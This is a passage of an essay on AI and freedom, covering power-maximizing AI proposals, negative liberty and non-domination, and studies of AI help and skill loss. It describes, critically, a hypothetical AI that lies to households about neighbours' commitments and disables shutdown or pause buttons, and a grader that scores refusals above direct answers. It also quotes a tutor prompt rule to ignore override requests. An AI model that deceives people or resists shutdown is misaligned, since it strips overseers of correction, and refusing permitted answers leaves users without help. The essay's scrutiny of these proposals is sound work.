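Heitzig and Potham write that their AI might also mislead people about how others will act, if the truth would leave everyone able to do less. In Claire's town, for instance, many households might pay for the flood wall only if they expect nearly all the others to pay. An AI could tell each household that the rest have already agreed. Everyone would then pay, the wall would go up, and the AI would record an increase in power. Rousseau's founders did something similar when they credited their laws to the gods.

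The AI might also resist people who try to switch it off. Under most of the assumptions that Heitzig and Potham consider, it would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed the button. It would usually leave a pause button working, but it might disable that too if people seemed too likely to press it or would lose a great deal of power without its help. The AI might also gain more power than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

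Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these possibilities and ask independent researchers to attack the whole approach. But they write that because the effects occur only when they increase the total, "it is not clear whether they should be considered undesirable". That would be a fair reply if the total included everything that matters about power. They think it almost certainly misses something, which is why their AI favours high-scoring actions without always taking the best one. A household that pays for the wall because of a lie may end up with more options, but it has lost the chance to decide based on the facts. Heitzig and Potham do suggest penalizing the AI when people hold false beliefs about one another. To reduce people's dependence on the system, they also suggest making it assume that it might one day malfunction or turn against them.

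Another proposal for maximizing freedom runs into a similar problem. The forum post *Freedom Is All We Need* suggests that a superintelligent AI should maximize the sum of how free everybody says they feel. This doesn't measure negative liberty, since a contented slave could give a high score. The post also warns that the AI could use drugs or brain implants to make people feel free. It adds rules that the AI may never break, whatever the effect on the total, such as not harming anyone and not separating loved ones without their consent. The proposal is tolerable mostly because of these rules, which limit what the AI may do instead of giving it something to maximize.

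### Doors that people close themselves

A theorist of negative liberty could reply that Heitzig and Potham aren't measuring negative liberty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counting options measures freedom in Berlin's negative sense only if the count treats nothing but other people's actions as reducing freedom and gives no option extra weight for being better. Heitzig and Potham's formula meets the second condition, since it treats all goals alike. It fails the first because an illness, a flood or a vow lowers the score just as a jailer would, which makes it a measure of ability.

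The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who locks his own door from the inside and destroys the key. He can't leave, but he isn't unfree, because nobody else has stopped him. If Martin keeps his vow only because he believes in it, and can leave whenever he likes, he has lost no negative liberty either. An AI that counted only other people's interference would not increase his liberty by banning the vow, and the ban itself would reduce it.

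It is different if the abbot locks the gate or the police bring runaway monks back, because then other people are closing Martin's doors. The AI can deal with the lock without interfering with the vow. The law treats people who sell themselves into slavery in roughly this way. Mill noted that in England and most other countries he thought civilized, such a contract was void, "neither enforced by law nor by opinion". A man could still work for somebody without pay for as long as he wished, but the courts wouldn't help his master keep him.

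Mill's reason for the rule would justify more than the rule itself. He argued that we leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself defeats this purpose by giving up all his later liberty in a single act. The principle of freedom, he concluded, can't require that the man be "free not to be free". This is hard to object to if it justifies only refusing to enforce the contract, but the same reason would support physically stopping him from going to work for his master, or stopping Martin at the monastery gate. Mill saw that his reasons were "of far wider application" than slavery, but thought the necessities of life limited them. Someone who distinguishes between declining to enforce a choice and preventing it doesn't need to rely on those necessities.

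Declining to enforce choices has a drawback too. If the smoker's car always follows her latest request, she can't use it to bind herself. Under the same rule, Odysseus's crew would have had to untie him when he asked. Mill thought people should generally keep their engagements, and most useful contracts would be worthless if nobody could enforce them. A car might reasonably hold her to an earlier instruction for an hour, perhaps even a day, but not for the rest of her life.

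Even a strict count of negative liberty can favour interference. Suppose the monastery is in a country where the AI can't do anything about the abbot's lock. If the AI bans the vow, it closes one of Martin's doors but prevents the abbot from closing six next year. The count still favours the ban, although it now includes only what people do to one another. The same reasoning applies when restricting one person would protect others. Mill warned that governments can easily abuse their power to prevent crime, because nearly everything a person may legitimately do could also make some crime easier. An AI that tried to minimize interference by everybody would therefore have a reason to watch everyone and restrict anyone who looked dangerous.

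### The kind master

An AI could strictly limit its own conduct and still hold enormous power over people. The political equivalent is the liberal-minded despot, who leaves his subjects alone but gives them no say in how they are governed. Berlin suggested that original thinkers and minorities had perhaps been persecuted less in the Prussia of Frederick the Great or the Austria of Josef II than in many democracies, although he thought self-government might protect liberty better on the whole.

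Carlsmith's paperclip makers come close to being such despots. Later in his story, they legally grow richer and more numerous until they have more power than everyone else combined. Carlsmith then asks the reader to suppose that, somehow, everyone knows they will go on respecting other people's rights. The main regret left is then that they'll use most of the universe for paperclips, which he thinks would be a catastrophic waste. But people living beside such a group wouldn't know that their rights would be respected, and could only hope so.

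Suppose one company runs the software in nearly every car. For ten years, every car has gone wherever its passenger asked. The company could change this overnight with an update, without consulting anyone, and no court would hear a complaint. Measured by interference, the passengers have lost no freedom, though Ruth may still feel uneasy when she gets in.

Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination explains why. In his definition, which *Digital Domination* quotes, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree. So is a wife who constantly flatters her husband to avoid his temper, even if the flattery always works. Pettit says that freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without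 penalty. Rousseau had the same thing in mind when he worried about personal dependence.

This idea stops the five steps as well as negative liberty does, since it involves no claim about what people really want. It also accounts for how people who live under someone else's power adjust to it, often before he has asked for anything. Counting open doors can miss this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that others adjust too. If a society lets husbands control their wives, employers may hesitate to offer a woman a job even if her own husband is kind.

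Non-domination also permits some interference. On Pettit's view, a law doesn't dominate people if they control those who make it and it has to follow the interests they avow, which excludes interests that only the ruler can see. Pettit remarks that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. *Digital Domination* explains that the lock improves the alcoholic's condition because it protects his ability to choose sobriety. Ruth's doctor could use the same explanation. A safer one is that the alcoholic asked for the lock and can get the key back, perhaps after a day's notice. The smoker could use her car in the same way, and she would be in its power only if it could decide to keep the key.

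*Digital Domination* applies the idea to the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. These systems influence what people do and believe, but those people have almost no power over them. One example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on the couple's other devices won't spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has stopped him from doing anything. The example is rather mild, since he is avoiding a nuisance, not placating a master. More seriously, companies and foreign governments can use these systems to influence elections, and national regulators struggle to hold the companies to account because they operate across borders and change their products quickly.

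Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have argued, in a paper that *Digital Domination* discusses, that government by algorithm could reduce domination. An algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials no discretion and never decides harshly out of hunger or pride, so citizens are in some ways better off than if they depended on a clerk's mood. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that this works only if citizens can challenge the algorithm's decisions, because otherwise the algorithm may just pass on the will of the people who built it.

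Their point about will fits a formula for approving loans better than an AI that makes plans. Heitzig and Potham's AI has an objective, takes steps to achieve it and may disable the button that would destroy it. Once it has, it can interfere with people at its own discretion, and nobody can make it stop. It is almost exactly Pettit's kind master. Its whole purpose is to give people more power, and it might do so for a century, but they would have no remedy if it stopped.

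Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination works better as a limit on the AI's own power than as a goal for it to promote. The most effective way for an AI to prevent every husband, employer and official from holding unchecked power over others might be to hold more power than all of them together, which would replace many small dominations with one very large one.

### How likely is interference?

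Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others, argue that non-domination adds nothing to negative liberty, because a proper measure of negative liberty already includes what Pettit is worried about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two parts of their argument.

One part concerns combinations of actions. A slave may be able to go to the market, and he may be able to refuse to flatter his master, but he can't do both. If we count combinations, he is less free than someone who can. The other part concerns probability. People under somebody's arbitrary power are more likely to suffer interference in the future, even if they have suffered none so far. Suppose each year there is a 2% chance that the car company will close 100 of Ruth's usual destinations. She would lose an average of two a year. If a law with real penalties cut the chance to 0.1%, she would lose an average of only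 one every ten years. Negative liberty therefore gives her a good reason to want the law.

Defenders of non-domination answer that improbability isn't enough. The kind husband is very unlikely to restrict his wife, but she still lives under his power. They say that to be free, she must live where others *cannot* interfere. But other people can always interfere, since anyone on the street might have a knife. So they require only that nobody can interfere with impunity, and then they have to explain how much punishment is enough. For example, they must decide whether a pedestrian counts as free if the courts prosecute 70% of stabbings. Any sufficiently large group could also gang up on anyone, so everybody seems to be under somebody's power.

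They have tried to narrow the requirement. One suggestion counts only groups whose members know each other's intentions and have an obvious plan for acting together. Another ignores a possible interference if nobody would behave differently on learning that it won't happen. In a society that expects husbands to be tolerant, learning that a particular husband is tolerant changes nobody's behavior, so his wife counts as free. Critics reply that this just means the interference is improbable enough to ignore. The encyclopedia presents the dispute as unsettled.

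The critics may well be right, but for AI the practical advice is much the same either way. Nobody outside the car company can easily check that the chance of interference is 2%. Passengers must get the figure from the company or perhaps from the software itself, and it may be out of date after the next update or a change of owner. An off switch, a rival company or a court that hears complaints protects them even if the figure is wrong. The encyclopedia notes that doubts about the concept need not count against the institutions its defenders recommend. Someone who cares only about negative liberty therefore has a good reason to want an AI that people can switch off.

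Negative liberty and Pettit's view give different answers only if the chance of interference is known to be zero. Suppose mathematicians proved that the software could never refuse a trip. A theorist of negative liberty would then have nothing to worry about. Pettit could say that the passengers still travel by the company's permission, but if the proof also covers anything the company might do, it is hard to see what the company could refuse them. Perhaps any remaining unease would be doubt about the proof.

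The user who handed over every decision could have complete freedom in both senses, non-interference and non-domination. Her assistant blocks nothing, and she can take back any decision or switch assistants whenever she likes. Yet after five years, she may be unable to choose a dinner without it. Neither kind of freedom gives the assistant a reason to care about that, so a developer who thinks it matters has to appeal to autonomy. The developer can still use negative liberty to limit how the assistant promotes autonomy. For example, the assistant may ask her what she feels like eating before it orders, but it may not withhold dinner until she answers.

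## Experiments on AI that makes users think for themselves

Asking a user what she feels like eating takes her a little effort, in the hope that she will stay able to choose. Researchers have tried similar ideas in experiments, mostly with maths problems, chess and pictures of meals. An AI could improve a user's answer, her skill, or how far the choice is her own, and the experiments don't all measure the same one. Suppose a woman asks an assistant which of two mortgages to take. She gets a better answer if she ends up with the cheaper loan, gains a skill if she could compare two loans without help next year, and makes her own choice if it follows from what she cares about, such as being free to move abroad in three years. She may get the cheaper loan by copying a good recommendation and learn nothing. She may also choose by her own values even if she is hopeless at the sums, as long as she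 tells the assistant about moving abroad.

### What users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that leave people less in charge of their lives. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and they studied its assistant, Claude. In their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
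- her value judgments are not true to her own values;
- her actions don't fit her values.

One example is a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower him by convincing him that the forest is only scrubland, or by pressing him to rank jobs above trees when he doesn't really rank them that way. It could also write a public comment for him that misstates his view, although he could have written an accurate one himself. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. Deferring to someone doesn't count in itself either.

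A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), as when the assistant confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The user who handed over every decision would probably count as a severe case, because she has outsourced decisions in many parts of her life. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

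In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where the transcript showed that users had acted against their own values or judged by someone else's, which was often clear because they said they regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote, and later said things like "it wasn't me". But people who had taken on a false belief with the assistant's help also gave above-average ratings, and most of them kept believing it.

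So people do sometimes like conversations that leave them less in charge of their lives, though this happens in a small share of conversations. The ratings are weaker evidence than the counts, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A person in distress might press thumbs-up because the assistant was kind to her, regardless of what it said about her ex-husband.

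Sharma and colleagues warn that "an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's" also risks disempowering the user, even if its developer meant it to give users what is good for them instead of what they like. They think people have to discover their values for themselves.

Their own test shows how hard it is to build this into a score. To find out whether preference models, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer, reward disempowering replies, they wrote 360 prompts likely to draw such replies and had another model grade the answers. When a user asked for a value judgment, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but a refusal could count as harmless. If a woman asked whether it would be wrong to skip her brother's wedding, for example, an assistant that gave its opinion could be graded worse than one that wouldn't discuss the matter.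 The smoker's car had the same problem, because its score ignored the trips it refused.

The standard preference model did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers should build empowerment into preference models. If developers use a grader like this one, they may well train an assistant to refuse.

### Thinking before accepting advice

Another approach leaves the advice available but makes people think before they use it. Doctors have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to make themselves think before a diagnosis, and researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. The approach resembles Levy's proposal that patients should have to hear from people who chose each option before making their own decision.

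In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, which the researchers made wrong a quarter of the time. Each person worked under two randomly chosen arrangements. One had no AI, and some showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing arrangements each added a step: people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

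The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think for themselves more than tripled their chance of being right when the AI was wrong, though they would have done better if they had never seen its suggestion. It made no real difference to their accuracy over all the questions, apparently because they also followed the AI's good advice a little less often.

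If these figures held for other AIs, making people think first would improve their answers only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower the share of right answers from about 69% to 65%. The five-point gap when the AI was right may be due to chance, and people might treat a more reliable AI differently. Still, as AI advice gets more accurate, improving answers becomes a weaker reason to make people think first. The case for it then has to depend on people's skill or on whose choice it is, and this experiment measured neither.

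People didn't mind the forcing arrangements much. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave these arrangements an average of 3.62 out of 5, against 3.78 when the suggestion appeared at once, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least.

The researchers also used a short questionnaire to split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the upper half's rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. The lower half's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The upper half liked and trusted the forcing arrangements less than those without forcing, while the lower half rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking less might benefit from stricter versions and still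 accept them. This may improve their answers, but it means pushing hardest on the people who least enjoy thinking because they object less.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and the researchers had hidden a mistake in three of the five plans. Some of the 214 participants had to name an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

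The question about assumptions did most to stop people from accepting bad plans, and it didn't make the work feel harder. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. Yet users thought the question about what would happen if a step changed was more helpful. A company that kept whichever question its users preferred would therefore have kept the less effective one. Again, the researchers measured how well people judged the work in front of them, not whether they became better at judging plans in general.

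### After the AI is gone

To measure skill, researchers have to test people without the AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with their notes and textbook, others could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor built on the same model.

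The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions that both systems received and the pupils never saw. The ordinary chatbot was told to follow the student's instructions carefully. The tutor was told to give hints, to "in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution", and to ignore requests to override this. The tutor resembles the assistant Koralus proposes, except that it had the right answer from the start.

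During practice, pupils with only textbooks scored about 28 out of 100, those with the chatbot 42, and those with the tutor nearly 65. In the exam they scored 32, 27 and 32. Compared with textbooks alone, the chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor, which withheld the answers, avoided nearly all of that loss, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those who had only textbooks.

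Besides withholding answers, the tutor had correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from teachers, while the chatbot got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's errors explained the poor exam marks. Pupils did worse in practice when the chatbot made logical errors, but these errors had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. This suggests that pupils had mostly copied its answers without taking in the reasoning. Current models would solve nearly all such problems, so pupils today would copy right answers and might learn just as little.

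The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured skill that students had retained for less than two hours. Dolan (2026) notes this limit in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* and adds that the trial covered one subject in one school. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might do more.

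A chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues lasted much longer. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, it ran for 12 weeks with 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger. They practised against a computer, and according to the researchers' *Research platform overview*, all of them got automatic tips when a position contained a best move worth looking for. One group could also press a button to see the move. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this group improved by 30%, while the group without the button improved by 64%.

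Nobody made the players press the button. They had one more option than the others and ended up worse at chess, yet counting their options would show a gain in freedom. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they knew they were relying on the button too much but used it more and more anyway. They were much like the smoker who hates her craving.

Two more experiments had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an AI that had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI did worse and gave up more often. The surprise may have caused some of this, since someone who has just lost a useful tool may skip a problem out of annoyance.

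*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle study in which people could choose whether to ask for help. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so the help may not have caused the gap. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

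### What people choose when they can

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot could have asked it for hints, but their most common message was a request for the answer. The chess players with a button also chose the easy kind of help. This is some evidence that people don't pick the more demanding version when they are free to, though neither experiment offered a choice between two assistants.

The pupils weren't necessarily acting against their own values. Their practice marks and the exam both counted towards their grades. If both counted equally, the chatbot raised the average pupil's combined mark by about 4 points out of 100. A boy who wanted good marks and didn't care about analytical geometry may have done what suited him. His teachers can reasonably say that he should learn geometry anyway, and schools have an authority over children that nobody has over Ruth. But the exam results aren't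 evidence that he secretly wanted to learn it.

Surveys don't show a strong demand for autonomy either. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI systems that differed on 11 ethical principles, including freedom and autonomy. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no preference for any principle except responsibility. But participants were choosing between descriptions, and someone who ignores the word "autonomy" on a list might still be angry when her assistant won't tell her the answer.

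The chess players' case is clearer because they themselves thought they used the button too much. A developer could let a player lock the button for an evening, as the smoker might ask her car to hold her to an earlier instruction. Players who locked the button would show that they wanted the harder version, and the others could keep using it.

### Approval afterwards

People might resent the effort at the time and be glad of it later, but the researchers didn't quite ask about this. Buçinca and colleagues asked whether people would like to use the system often, and Ghosh and colleagues asked 12 people in interviews which kind of question they would want in everyday tools. The answers show whether people liked a tool, but not whether they later thought it had been right to impose it on them.

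Suppose researchers gave 100 people an assistant that withholds answers and another 100 an ordinary one, then asked them a year later whether they were glad they had the version they got. If 80 people in each group said yes, the two assistants would do equally well judged by later approval. But the people who had to work things out may have come to value effort, while the others may have come to value their free evenings. Each group would be judging its assistant by values that using it had helped to form.

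That isn't always a reason to distrust them. Algebra lessons, for example, make a student better able to judge algebra lessons. But people's approval is poor evidence if they would have approved even if the treatment had failed. The school trial suggests that they might. Pupils with the tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it, although they did no better than pupils with textbooks. Pupils with the chatbot did worse than those with textbooks and didn't notice. The Claude users who gave a thumbs-up to misleading conversations also hadn't noticed that they were misled.

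The evidence would be better if 80 people were glad in the first group and only 30 in the second. A developer could fairly take that as a sign that withholding answers is good for people like these, and offer the harder assistant more widely. But, as with the thanks that Ruth's doctor hoped for, a woman's approval in December can't show that she chose the harder assistant in January. It also doesn't justify making the other 20 people spend a year working for something they still don't want.

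Researchers could instead describe both assistants to people beforehand, report what earlier users had gained and lost, and let each person pick one and switch at any time. The assistant would then have had no chance to shape the choice. But people who pick the harder version probably differ from those who don't, so researchers could learn little about its effect on skill by comparing the two groups afterwards. To measure that effect, they could take 300 people who had asked for the harder version, give it to half of them at random, and test everyone without AI a year later.
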